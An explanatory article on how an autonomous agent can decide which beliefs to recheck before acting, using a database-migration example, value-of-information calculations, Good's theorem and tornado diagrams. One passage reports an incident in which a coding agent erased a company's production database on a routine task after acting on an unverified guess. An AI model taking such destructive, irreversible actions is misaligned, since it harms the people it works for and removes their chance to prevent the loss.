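# Deciding which beliefs an autonomous agent should recheck

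## What rechecking a belief involves

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. It bases its choices on beliefs, which here means anything it treats as true when choosing, including things it hasn't put into words. Some of those beliefs will be wrong or out of date. Testing them takes money or time, so an agent with many beliefs can recheck only a few before it acts. Decision analysts and AI researchers have proposed several rules for picking which beliefs to recheck, and these rules often lead to different choices.

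Suppose, for example, that an agent looking after a company's servers must choose tonight between migrating the company's database to a new system ("go") and waiting. Waiting is worth 0. Going is worth 100, minus a loss for each of three beliefs that proves false: that the backup is complete, that traffic will be low, and that the licence price is unchanged. The beliefs are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the odds of the others. A fourth uncertainty, the exchange rate, is equally likely to add or subtract 100, whichever action the agent takes.

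| Belief or uncertainty | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is complete | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Traffic will be low | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| The licence price is unchanged | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Exchange rate | even odds, up or down | plus or minus 100 under either action | 0 |

A probability is a degree of confidence expressed as a number. The 4% means that over a hundred nights on which the evidence looked like this, the agent would expect to find about four incomplete backups. To get the expected value of an action, one multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Because the losses here simply add, the sum is short:

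100 − 40 − 15 − 20 = 25

The effect of the exchange rate averages out to zero for both actions. Going ahead with the migration therefore has an expected value of 25, compared with 0 for waiting, so an agent that checks nothing goes ahead. The 25 is an average over many such nights, and the result on any one night is different. Leaving the exchange rate aside, the migration is worth 100 if all three beliefs hold (a chance of about 34%) and minus 990 if all three fail.

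Suppose the agent can check one of these four things before it commits. Which should it choose? The licence price is equally likely to turn out well or badly. The backup is almost certainly complete, but it would be a disaster if it weren't. The good and bad exchange-rate outcomes differ by 200.

### What a check costs and what it can miss

A check is any step that tests a belief and uses money, time, or someone's attention. The agent might read a record, query a live system, search, or ask a person. Testing the backup uses up some of the quiet hours of the night, and asking an engineer may mean waking them. The agent's checking budget is the number of checks it can make, or the total resources it can use on them, before it must act.

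Checks also differ in reliability. An imperfect check can miss an error or raise a false alarm. If the migrating agent lists the backup files and sees all the expected names, it has some evidence that the backup is good, but a corrupted file would still have the right name. Restoring the whole backup onto a spare machine is much closer to a perfect check, which always reveals the truth, but it takes far longer.

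This difference mattered in an outage at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer who meant to clear the data directory of a secondary database server ran the command on the primary one, and removed around 300 GB before stopping it. The team then found that the storage for daily backups was empty. The backup program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so the program had stopped with an error. Failed jobs triggered email alerts, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature, so the staff went on believing that they had backups. Because of that false belief, they also wrongly assumed those backups were enough, and left another kind of snapshot switched off for the database servers.

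GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for unrelated work. It still lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Looking inside the storage bucket on an ordinary day would have revealed the problem with almost no effort.

### Why a belief goes stale

A stale belief was correct when the agent formed it but has since become false. It is harder to suspect than a belief that was false from the start, because the agent's records all support it.

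*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that repays a friend for dinner through a payment app. The user gives it the friend's phone number. The assistant uses the number to find the friend's payment address in the contacts, sends the money and stores the address for next time. Later the number passes to someone else, and no message or log entry reports the change. When the user makes the same request again, the assistant recalls its note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. The note accurately recorded what the assistant had seen, and it matched the request exactly. Only a query to the live contacts list could have revealed the change.

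The assistant in this story has three options, and each has a price. It can trust the note, check it, or work the answer out again from scratch. Let *p* be the chance that the fact has changed, *L* the loss from acting on the old version, *c* the cost of a check and *S* the cost of starting over. Trusting the note costs *pL* on average. Starting over costs *S* every time, even when nothing has changed. Checking costs *c*, plus *S* on the occasions when the note turns out to be wrong. If the check is perfect and reusing a good note is practically free, checking beats trusting when

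*p* × (*L* − *S*) > *c*

and it beats starting over when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *S*. The size of *L* depends heavily on what the agent is doing. As Ren and Zhang point out, a stale answer to a question leaves the user with an outdated piece of text, while a stale belief behind an action can send money or delete files, and the agent may have no way to undo either.

The agent received no sign that its belief about the contact had gone stale. In other cases, it receives evidence that overturns a belief without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for assistants with long memories, distinguishes two ways this happens. In the first, both remarks are about the same subject. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, without saying that they have left Seattle. In the second, a user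 who cycles to work every day reports a broken leg, and the assistant has to infer from a fact about health that the commute is affected. The agent may need no further query in such cases, because the evidence is already in the conversation, but it has to notice that the evidence casts doubt on an old belief.

To recheck a belief, an agent has to find the current record, which may not be the one the belief came from. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes memories that each link to the record behind them, and defines a memory as stale when a newer record has withdrawn what it states. The link remains correct, because the memory did come from the older record, but an agent that rereads only that record will find its stale belief confirmed.

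### Three questions to keep apart

Someone deciding what to check can easily confuse three questions: whether the belief is likely to be wrong, whether a different action would be best if it were wrong, and how much the agent would then lose by acting on it anyway.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on a method that began in military planning, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it and "vulnerable" if future events could well overturn it. Dewar gives the example of a restaurant dinner for two. Any version of the plan depends on the other person being free that evening, so that assumption is load-bearing. It may also be very vulnerable on a first date, but it is fairly solid on a spouse's birthday. Dewar tells planners to concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, because those produce the worst surprises.

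"Load-bearing" still combines the second question with the third, and extending the dinner example shows the difference. A belief is decision-relevant if its truth or falsity could change which action is best. Regret is the loss from the chosen action compared with the best action given the true facts. Suppose the restaurant has raised its prices. The couple will pay more than they expected, but if they would still rather eat there than stay at home, their belief about the price was not decision-relevant and they have no regret. Calling earlier would have saved them nothing. Now suppose instead that one of two equally good tables is taken. The belief that it was free is decision-relevant, because they must sit at the other table, but hardly anything is at stake.

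The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after a check instead of before it, not counting the resources the check uses. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Value of information*, it depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and "how much of an improvement that change would be". Doubt about the belief matters because a nearly certain belief will seldom turn out to be false, but checking a doubtful belief still has little value if the result is unlikely to change the decision or would improve it only slightly.

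*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows that whether an agent should recheck a belief can depend on how it will use that belief. In its example, an agent remembers a shipping address that the user supplied sixty days ago. Nothing has contradicted the address, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. If the parcel holds routine printed documents, rechecking is more trouble than a mistake would be, so the agent should send it. If the parcel is valuable, the agent should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the agent can't distinguish them with a score based only on the memory's age, source, confidence or other properties.

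The same paper sorts memories into nested groups. Relevant memories relate to the task, and a search of the agent's memory returns these. Some of them are action-supporting, meaning that the correctness of the action depends on them. An action-supporting memory is critical if an error in it would materially change the loss from going ahead. Wang and colleagues would use the agent's limited checks on the critical memories. Even that group can be too wide. The memory of the restaurant's prices would be critical if they had risen enough, even though the couple would still go. The paper therefore adds a separate test, under which a check is worth making only if it can change what the agent does next.

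In the migration example, the table gives the answer to the first question and the loss that each false belief would cause. The belief about the licence price is the most likely to be false, and the belief about the backup would cause the largest loss if false. The table does not show whether finding either belief false would change the best action. Determining that requires comparing "go" and "wait" under each possible result of the check.

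### Where a language-model agent gets its beliefs

Most current autonomous agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text that can produce and interpret language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), the model works in a loop, reasoning about the goal, choosing an action and observing the outcome until the task is done.

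Such an agent gets its beliefs from at least four sources, the earliest of which is training. The text a model learns from stops at a fixed date, so the model lacks newer information, and *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) gives current financial data as an example. If the migrating agent's belief about the licence price comes from training, the price is at least as old as that cutoff, and the agent probably has no record of where it came from.

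Stored memories are meant to help with this. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, treats them as a bridge between knowledge fixed at training and a changing environment. But a memory can become outdated any time after the agent writes it down, as happened to the assistant with the old payment address. An agent can also pick up beliefs from the user's request. A user who writes "the backup finished this afternoon, so migrate tonight" gives an instruction and a factual claim in one sentence, and the agent may act on the claim without considering whether it is true. In one test from Chao and colleagues, the user asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, saying they ride every day, after the conversation has already revealed the broken leg.

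The remaining source is the agent's own earlier work. The agent reads a tool's output at one step, draws a conclusion, and builds on that conclusion several steps later. The user may never see the steps in between, so the agent may be the only one who can catch an error in them.

None of these sources gives the agent a direct view of the facts. *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that agents receive only partial and noisy observations, such as user messages and tool outputs, and proposes that they store several candidate conclusions, each with a probability, instead of just one. An agent that does this has an estimate to enter in the "chance it is false" column. Most beliefs have no such estimate because nobody has stated them. For example, Dewar's diner may not think to ask whether the guest eats seafood, and the GitLab engineer took it for granted that the command was running on the secondary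 server.

Agents that can delete things can do the same kind of damage. In April 2026 a coding agent working on a routine task erased the database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental businesses, as Farrant reported in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (2026). The agent's later account, which appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, includes the line "I guessed instead of verifying." This line is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce such a sentence without any insight into what went wrong.

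### Four rival rules

Under the first rule, expected value of information, the agent estimates how much each check would improve its choice, subtracts the resources the check would use, and starts with the largest net gain. Under the second, sensitivity analysis, it varies one belief at a time and checks the one that changes the outcome most. The third rule is to check whichever belief is most uncertain or has gone longest without a check. The fourth is to check the premises of an action every time, regardless of how likely they are to be wrong or how much is at stake. Ren and Zhang built an agent memory around a version of the fourth rule, in which a stored answer can be reused only while the facts that justified it still hold in the live system.

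The rules need very different amounts of knowledge. To use the first, the agent must have odds and losses for each belief and know what else it could do. Sensitivity analysis can use a range of values for each input, without odds. A rule based on age needs little more than a date for each belief. Checking every premise takes no numbers, but it requires a complete list of what the action depends on, which an agent may not be able to write if it has never stated some of its beliefs.

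## Checking by expected value of information

Decision analysts worked out this rule around 1960 for businesses that could buy evidence before making a decision, for example by testing a few parts from a delivery before accepting the rest. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), the decision maker lists the possible actions, the possible states of the world, and the available experiments with their possible results, and supplies the probabilities and a number for how good each combination would be. For each result an experiment might have, Raiffa and Schlaifer find the best action. They average the values of these actions over the results and subtract the value of the best action available without the experiment. The experiment is worth buying if the difference is larger than its cost.

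The main argument for the rule is that an agent checks a belief in order to act well, so the value of a check must depend on the consequences of acting. Howard (1966) made this point in *Information Value Theory* by criticizing Claude Shannon's measure of information, which was devised for communication systems and depends only on probabilities. If losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information by this measure. Howard was not surprised that attempts to use it outside communications had mostly "come to grief", because a theory that ignores consequences can't describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker.

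The value of information is in the same units as the payoffs, so an agent can compare it directly with the payoff it would give up to make a check. It can also compare checks on completely different subjects, and it can stop when no remaining check is worth what it would give up. An agent that only ranks its beliefs by age or doubt knows which to check first, but it needs another rule for when to stop.

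Raiffa and Schlaifer thought a decision maker should begin with a "purely intuitive" step, picking out the courses of action that seem worth considering. The decision maker should then formally analyze only the parts of the problem where they believe analysis will be worthwhile, and sometimes there are no such parts.

### The definitions

Write E(*a*) for the expected payoff of action *a* on what the agent knows now, and E(*a* | *x*) for its expected payoff once the agent knows that the belief *X* has the value *x* (for the backup, "complete" or "incomplete"). The value of perfect information on *X* is the expectation, over the possible values of *X*, of the best action's expected payoff given that value, minus the best expected payoff now:

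value of perfect information on *X* = average over *x* of [ max over *a* of E(*a* | *x*) ] − max over *a* of E(*a*)

In the first term, the agent learns *x* before choosing, so its action can depend on *x*. In the second, it must choose one action without knowing *x*. If the same action is best for every *x*, the two terms are equal and the check has no value.

The value of perfect information on all beliefs together has the same form, except that *x* now stands for a complete description of the facts. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that this value equals the expected regret (which they call "opportunity loss") of acting now, so the agent should not spend more than this on checks of any kind. After some checks, the limit on further spending is the expected regret that remains. Raiffa and Schlaifer observe that even a very small experiment often removes most of the expected regret.

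For an imperfect check, replace the true value *x* with the result *r* that the agent will see:

value of the check = average over *r* of [ max over *a* of E(*a* | *r*) ] − max over *a* of E(*a*)

To use this formula, the agent must also estimate how often the check catches a false belief and how often it wrongly flags a true one. Bayes' theorem then gives the belief's revised probability after each possible result. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the value the formula gives the expected value of sample information. Subtracting the expected cost of the check gives what they call the expected net gain of sampling, which the rule uses to rank checks.

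The subtraction works only if costs and payoffs share a unit and can be added. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that this is less restrictive than it looks. A clinic director choosing between two drugs might measure everything in patients cured, including the cost of a trial to the patients in it. A manager who would pay some fixed sum to avoid an administrative nuisance can deduct that sum wherever the nuisance would occur. The migrating agent could likewise assign a sum to waking an engineer. The assumption fails if the cost of the check depends on what the agent does afterwards. For instance, if testing the backup uses up the quiet hours, the loss may be nothing if the agent then waits but large if it migrates.

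### The values in the migration example

Going ahead is worth 25 on average and waiting is worth 0. For each belief, the table shows what going ahead would be worth after a perfect check, with the other beliefs still uncertain.

| Belief checked | "Go" if true | "Go" if false | Best action if false | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is complete | 65 | −935 | wait | 37.4 |
| Traffic will be low | 40 | −10 | wait | 3 |
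| The licence price is unchanged | 45 | 5 | go | 0 |

Take the backup first. With probability 96% the agent learns that it is complete and goes ahead, which is worth 65. With probability 4% it learns otherwise and waits, which is worth 0. So the value of the check is

0.96 × 65 + 0.04 × 0 − 25 = 37.4

The same calculation for traffic gives 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 − 25 = 3. If the licence price had changed, going ahead would still be worth 5, so the agent would go ahead whatever the check showed, and checking the price is worth nothing.

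The exchange rate is also worth 0. If it moves up, going is worth 125 and waiting 100; if it moves down, they are worth −75 and −100. Going is better by 25 in both cases. (A tornado diagram, which ranks inputs by how far each one moves the outcome, would put the exchange rate above both traffic and the licence price.)

An agent that learned all four facts would gain 37.4, the same as if it learned only whether the backup is complete. If the backup is incomplete, the agent should wait whatever else is true. If it is complete, the agent should go ahead, because even with heavy traffic and a changed price the migration is still worth 10. The regret calculation gives the same number. Going ahead without a check is a mistake only on the 4% of nights when the backup is incomplete, and on those nights it loses 935 on average compared with waiting, so the expected regret is 0.04 × 935 = 37.4. The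 agent should never spend more than 37.4 on checking before this migration.

Two checks together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. Checking traffic and price together is worth 4.5, although the separate values are 3 and 0. An agent that checks only traffic waits whenever traffic will be high. If it also knows that the price is unchanged, going is worth 10 even in high traffic, so it can go on those nights. They make up 15% of all nights, which adds 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. Checking traffic and the backup together is worth 37.4, less than the sum of 40.4. Once the agent has confirmed that the backup is complete, going is worth 80 in low traffic and 30 in high traffic, so it goes either way and a traffic check is worth nothing. The table therefore gives values for the *first* check only, which matters for an agent choosing several checks one after another.

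Now suppose that the agent can't restore the whole backup and has only a quicker test, which catches 80% of bad backups and never raises a false alarm. An alarm has a probability of 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2%, and the agent then waits. On the other 96.8% of nights it goes ahead. Those nights include the 0.8% on which the backup is bad and the test has missed it:

0.96 × 65 + 0.008 × (−935) − 25 = 29.92

The quick test has 80% of the value of the full restore, which is the perfect test. The full restore is worth 7.48 more, so the agent should prefer it only if the extra hours cost less than that.

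False alarms reduce the quick test's value because they make the agent wait when it should have gone ahead. If the test also raised an alarm on 10% of good backups, three out of four alarms would be false. The agent should still wait after every alarm, because going ahead with a one-in-four chance of a bad backup is worth −185. The test would then be worth 23.68. With a false-alarm rate above about 48%, an alarm would be such weak evidence that the agent should go ahead anyway, so the test would have no value even though it would still catch 80% of bad backups.

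### How good the numbers have to be

The agent can choose between these checks without knowing that the chance of a bad backup is exactly 4%. If the chance were 1%, checking the backup would be worth 9.35 and checking traffic would be worth nothing. At 20%, the values would be 52 and nothing. The backup comes first at any probability strictly between 0 and 100%, provided the other numbers in the example are right. The probability matters much more when deciding whether to run the backup check at all. If the check takes 15 in the same units, it is worth running at 4% but not at 1%.

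More doubt can also make a check less valuable. The value rises until the chance of a bad backup reaches 6.5%, where going and waiting are equally good, and then falls. At a 50% chance, checking would be worth 32.5, less than at 4%, because the agent would already be planning to wait and the check could help only by showing that it was safe to go.

Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest testing whether a probability represents what someone really thinks by trying it out on imaginary evidence. In one of their examples, a bettor who would give odds of 3 to 1 that the Democrats will win an election imagines a sample of 100 voters in which only 45 plan to vote Democratic. Under the distribution they fitted to the bettor's opinions, the odds should now be 6 to 4. If the bettor would still offer nearly 3 to 1, or would switch to betting against the Democrats, then something was wrong with the original numbers,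 and it is better to find that out before running the analysis. The migrating agent could similarly ask itself whether, after a clean result from the quick test, it would really put the chance of a bad backup at 0.8%.

Beliefs that the agent treats as certain are a harder problem. If it puts the probability of a bad backup at 0%, checking has no expected value, and the rule gives it no reason to check. The standard tools for building decision models can leave such beliefs out altogether. Owen's *The Use of Influence Diagrams in Structuring Complex Decision Problems* describes drawing a diagram of uncertain quantities by starting from the payoff and repeatedly asking the client which variable they would most like to know. In Owen's example, a company is deciding how much new production capacity to build, and market size doesn't appear in the diagram if the client is already sure of it. This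 is efficient when the client is right, but the staff at GitLab were sure that they had daily backups, and an analyst using this procedure with them would probably have left backups out of the diagram.

### Howard's clairvoyant

Howard's own example is a company bidding for a contract. It is unsure what the work will cost and considers every figure between 0 and 1 equally likely. It is also unsure of the lowest rival bid, which could be anything between 0 and 2. If the company bids less than the rival, it wins the contract and earns its bid minus its cost. Otherwise it earns nothing. For a bid of *b* between 0 and 2, the chance of winning is 1 − *b*/2 and the average profit from winning is *b* − 1/2, so the expected profit is

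(1 − *b*/2) × (*b* − 1/2)

The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. A perfect clairvoyant then offers, for a fee, to reveal the company's cost, the rival's bid, or both.

| What the company learns | Its best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 1 plus half its cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | just below the rival, if the rival bids over 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
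| Both | just below the rival, if the rival bids more than the company's cost | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own cost, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. This is because a company that knows the rival's bid can decide whether to win. If it knows only its own cost, it can avoid taking on work at a loss, but it still has to guess what bid will win. A company that knows both can never lose money. The two facts together are worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, as with traffic and the licence price.

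Howard uses the imaginary clairvoyant as an upper limit and compares it to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers measure real ones. No real study of the company's costs can be worth more than perfect knowledge of them, so the company shouldn't hire cost accountants to reduce that uncertainty unless they charge well under 1/96. An agent can use the same limit to rule out checks. Even a perfect traffic forecast is worth only 3 to the migrating agent, so it can reject a forecast that costs 5 without knowing how accurate it is. To establish that a check is worth buying, the agent needs the formula for imperfect checks. Howard notes that the theory extends to clairvoyants who are imperfect through chance, incompetence or "mendacity", although the paper doesn't work through such a case.

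### Estimating the value by simulation

The migration has three relevant beliefs with two values each, so an analyst can calculate the expected value of information by hand. This is generally impractical for a model with dozens of uncertain quantities, many of them continuous and some correlated, so analysts estimate the value by simulation. They draw random values for the uncertain inputs, run the model to calculate each action's value, and average the results over many draws.

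The direct method uses two nested loops to value information on a single input. The outer loop draws a value for that input. The inner loop holds the value fixed, draws many sets of values for the other inputs, averages the payoff of each action, and records the highest average. After repeating this for many outer draws, the analyst averages the recorded payoffs and subtracts the expected payoff of the action that is best now. A thousand draws in each loop require a million runs of the model. If the inputs are correlated, the inner draws have to come from the distribution of the other inputs *given* the fixed one, which can be slow and awkward to sample from.

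Strong and Oakley (2013), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, found a way to do without the inner loop:

1. Draw a large number of complete sets of inputs and run the model once on each, recording the payoff of every action.
2. Sort the runs by the input of interest.
3. Cut the sorted list into groups of equal size. Within a group, the input has nearly the same value in every run, while the other inputs vary much as they would in an inner loop.
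4. In each group, average the payoff of each action and keep the highest average.
5. Average those highest figures over the groups, and subtract the highest overall average payoff.

The same runs can be used for every input by sorting them again. For a yes-or-no belief, sorting produces two groups. In a million simulated nights of the migration example, about 960,000 would have a complete backup, with an average payoff from going ahead close to 65, and about 40,000 would have a bad one, with an average close to −935. These figures are enough to calculate the 37.4.

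The estimate depends on the group size. With one run per group, the analyst picks the best action for each run with full hindsight, and so estimates the value of knowing everything. In the migration example, every belief would appear to be worth 37.4, including the licence price, which is worth nothing. With all the runs in one group, every belief appears worthless. Strong and Oakley recommend choosing the smallest group size at which the estimated upward error falls below some small limit. In one of their tests, with a million runs, the estimate was stable for group sizes from 100 to 100,000. Groups of 1,000 gave £612.63, while a much more precise calculation gave £612.38.

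The method's test case was a made-up choice between two medical treatments with 19 uncertain inputs. For 13 of those inputs, perfect information was worth less than a penny, even though the treatment with the higher average benefit came out ahead in only 54% of the simulated cases. The new method was about 4 times as fast as the two-loop method when the correlated inputs were easy to sample, and about 800 times as fast when they weren't. Its standard errors were also smaller. An agent deciding what to check would also benefit from quickly discarding most of its inputs, although it would have to count the time spent on the calculation against that benefit.

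### Why health economists were slow to adopt it

Health economics is a useful test of whether people will use the rule, because the field already has most of what the rule requires. Analysts who advise health services on which treatments to fund build models of costs and benefits, and bodies such as the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommend running simulations to explore the uncertainty. But Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, reported that uptake had been slow, and gave two main reasons.

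One drawback of this method is that its results are hard to interpret. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a reader has some idea of what counts as high, but a value of information has no upper limit in theory. If an analyst reports that information on a drug's side effects is worth £600, the reader still has to work out whether that is a lot. This seems less of a problem for an agent that has a price for each check, because it can compare that price with the value of the information.

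The other reason, which Heath and colleagues consider perhaps the more important, is computation. The value of learning every input at once is easy to estimate from simulations that analysts already run, but it has little practical use because hardly any study could settle all the inputs. Decision makers want to know which particular inputs deserve research, and estimating the value of learning those used to require nested loops. An agent deciding which belief to check likewise needs a separate value for each belief.

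Of the faster methods they compared, Heath and colleagues recommend one based on regression. For each possible action, the analyst plots the payoff in every simulated run against the input of interest and fits a flexible curve through the points. The height of the curve at each input value estimates the action's expected payoff at that value. The analyst then takes the height of the highest curve at each simulated value, averages those heights, and subtracts the highest average payoff of any single action. Unlike sorting, this also works for several inputs together, so it could be used to find cases like traffic and price. It gets harder as the number of inputs grows, because some kinds of curve then have too many coefficients to fit.

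Heath and colleagues also describe a method by Sadatsafavi and others, in which the analyst looks for the few points along the sorted list where the best action changes. If the best action never changes, the value of information is zero, but an analyst who tells the program to find one change anyway will get a positive value from random variation. An agent that looks for a reason to check the licence price could make the same mistake.

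Despite the difficulties, Heath and colleagues prefer measures of the expected value of information to reporting only the probability that a treatment is the right choice, because that probability doesn't reflect how bad a wrong choice would be.

### Good's theorem

None of the values in the migration example is negative, and under ordinary assumptions none could be. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities in the standard way. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, and the migration payoffs serve as utilities here. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published an early version of the argument in 1931.

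The proof is short. Let *a*\* be the action that is best now. After any result *r*, the agent can still choose *a*\*, so the best action given *r* is at least as good as *a*\* given *r*:

max over *a* of E(*a* | *r*) ≥ E(*a*\* | *r*)

Averaging both sides over all possible results gives the expected payoff with the check on the left and E(*a*\*), the best expected payoff without it, on the right. The check has positive value if some result with positive probability would make another action strictly better than *a*\*.

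The theorem is about averages, so a free check can easily make things worse on a particular night. Suppose the migrating agent checks traffic, learns that it will be high, and waits. On 96% of such nights the backup is fine, and waiting gives up a migration worth 50 or 10, depending on the licence price. On the other 4% the backup is bad, and waiting avoids a loss of 950 or 990. The check is worth 3 on average only because of those rare nights, so it is worth nothing once the agent knows that the backup is complete.

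Good's proof covers imperfect checks, as long as the agent can tell what the result was. But a garbled log entry might leave the agent fairly confident that a backup job finished but unsure what the entry said. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the theorem to this case, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising probabilities when the evidence is uncertain.

### When free information can do harm

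Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked when someone might pay to avoid free data. They found exceptions to Good's result by relaxing his proof's assumptions about probability.

One of them involves infinitely many possibilities. Standard probability theory requires that the chances of an infinite list of separate possibilities add up to the chance that one of them occurs. Some theorists drop this requirement, for example to spread belief evenly over all the whole numbers, giving each a chance of zero. The averaging step in the proof can then fail, and an agent may prefer one action now while knowing that every possible result would lead it to prefer another. This hardly matters for an agent with a short list of true-or-false beliefs, but it could matter if the agent relied on a statistical model that treated an unlimited range of values as equally likely.

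Another exception is more relevant because it arises for agents that decline to give a single probability. Suppose a job is equally likely to have succeeded or failed, and the next step is worth 100 if it succeeded and −60 if it failed. The expected payoff is 20, so the agent should take the step. It can first look at a status light, which is green for one outcome and red for the other, but nobody knows which is which. The agent says only that the chance of green meaning success is somewhere between 0 and 1. Once it sees either colour, the chance that the job succeeded could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that judges each action by its worst expected payoff will then refuse to take the step, so looking at the light reduces its expected payoff from 20 to 0.

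This widening of uncertainty is called *dilation*, and *When Ignorance Is Bliss* describes how an agent can avoid it by ignoring the information. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds more generally that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories now available, though it acknowledges that its approach to sequences of decisions could be disputed. An agent could have this problem if it stored ranges such as "between 1% and 20%" and planned for the worst. An agent that assigned even odds to the meaning of the light would avoid the problem, since neither colour would change its estimate and it would go ahead as before.

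For software agents, the most worrying exception is probably one that concerns the agent's own reliability. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's argument presupposes an agent that is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that is unsure of this can be rationally required to turn down information that is both free and relevant. The migration example gives an idea of how unreliable the agent would have to be. Suppose that, whatever a perfect check reveals, the agent has a chance *m* of misreading it and doing the opposite of what it should. The value of the traffic check becomes

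0.7 × (1 − *m*) × 40 + 0.3 × *m* × (−10) − 25 = 3 − 31*m*

If the agent misreads about one result in ten, it is better off not checking traffic. For the backup, the threshold is about 37%, so an agent that misread a fifth of its results should still check the backup but not traffic. An agent built on a language model can misinterpret a tool's output or give a minor warning too much weight, so it can't take Good's assumption for granted.

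The theorem also depends on the check leaving everything else as it was. In Howard's example, the rival bids the same whether or not the company has consulted a clairvoyant, but a rival who heard about the clairvoyant might bid differently. An agent that asks a supplier whether a price has changed may give the supplier the idea of changing it. Restoring a backup on a busy server can cause the slowdown the agent was worried about. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual reply to supposed exceptions, which is that they all involve a hidden downside of learning that, once stated, can be included in the calculation like any other. That reply works well for the busy server, but it is less helpful for the agent that misreads its results, which would first have to know how often it misreads them.

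In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow go further and argue that Good's theorem may be false. They would replace "look before you leap" with "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and they think looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Their advice agrees with the calculation about the licence price, because the agent would migrate whatever it found, so its action would not depend on the answer.

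## Checking by sensitivity and tornado diagrams

An agent that has no probabilities for its beliefs can still use sensitivity analysis to find the belief that affects the outcome most, and check that one. A tornado diagram shows the results as a bar chart. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry for health economists, describes bars that run between the results for two "plausible but extreme values" of an input. The widest bars normally go at the top, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado.

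### Building the diagram

The textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (SmartOrg, 2021) gives a procedure that needs nothing more than a spreadsheet:

1. Give every input a base value, ideally its median, and calculate the outcome.
2. Choose a low and a high value for each input. The book uses figures that the true value has a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding.
3. Set one input to its low value and then to its high value, keeping all the others at base, and record the two outcomes.
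4. Draw a bar between those outcomes, repeat for every other input, and sort the bars by width.

Inputs that rise and fall together should share a bar in a tornado diagram. In the book's case, a medical device maker expected the same price pressure to affect all its products, so the analysts varied the four price growth rates together.

In the base case for the migration, all three beliefs are true and the exchange rate has no effect, so going ahead is worth 100. The last column of the table gives the value of a perfect check for comparison.

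| Input | "Go" at the good end | "Go" at the bad end | Width of the bar | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is complete | 100 | −900 | 1,000 | 37.4 |
| Exchange rate | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Traffic will be low | 100 | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| The licence price is unchanged | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The chart ranks the backup first, so an agent with only one check would choose correctly. But if it couldn't test the backup that night, it would waste its check on the exchange rate instead of looking up the traffic forecast, which could help.

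### Why people use it

A tornado diagram for a model with 20 inputs takes 41 runs, one for the base case and two for each input, while nested simulation loops can take a million runs for a single input. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, suggest that analysts fall back on such charts because the charts require only a range for each input. An analyst may also be making a forecast that other people will use for decisions the analyst knows nothing about, and without a list of actions to compare, the analyst can't calculate a value of information in the usual way.

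The chart can also settle arguments about an input's range. *Decision Analysis for Managers* (Charlesworth, 2013) describes experts who disagree, "sometimes passionately", about what the range should be. If the analyst charts the widest range any of them proposes and the bar is still near the bottom, they can stop arguing. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a changed licence price would cost the migration 10 or 40. Even at 40, the price has the shortest bar. The chart ranks it correctly in this example, because checking the price is worth nothing.

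This kind of screening can remove most of a long list. SmartOrg's textbook describes analyses that begin with 50 or 60 decisions and uncertainties, drop to 10 or 20 after discussion, and end with 5 to 10 after sensitivity analysis. It says that the top three or four inputs usually account for 80 to 90 percent of the effects of uncertainty. (The book measures an input's share by squaring the width of its bar and dividing by the sum of all the squared widths.)

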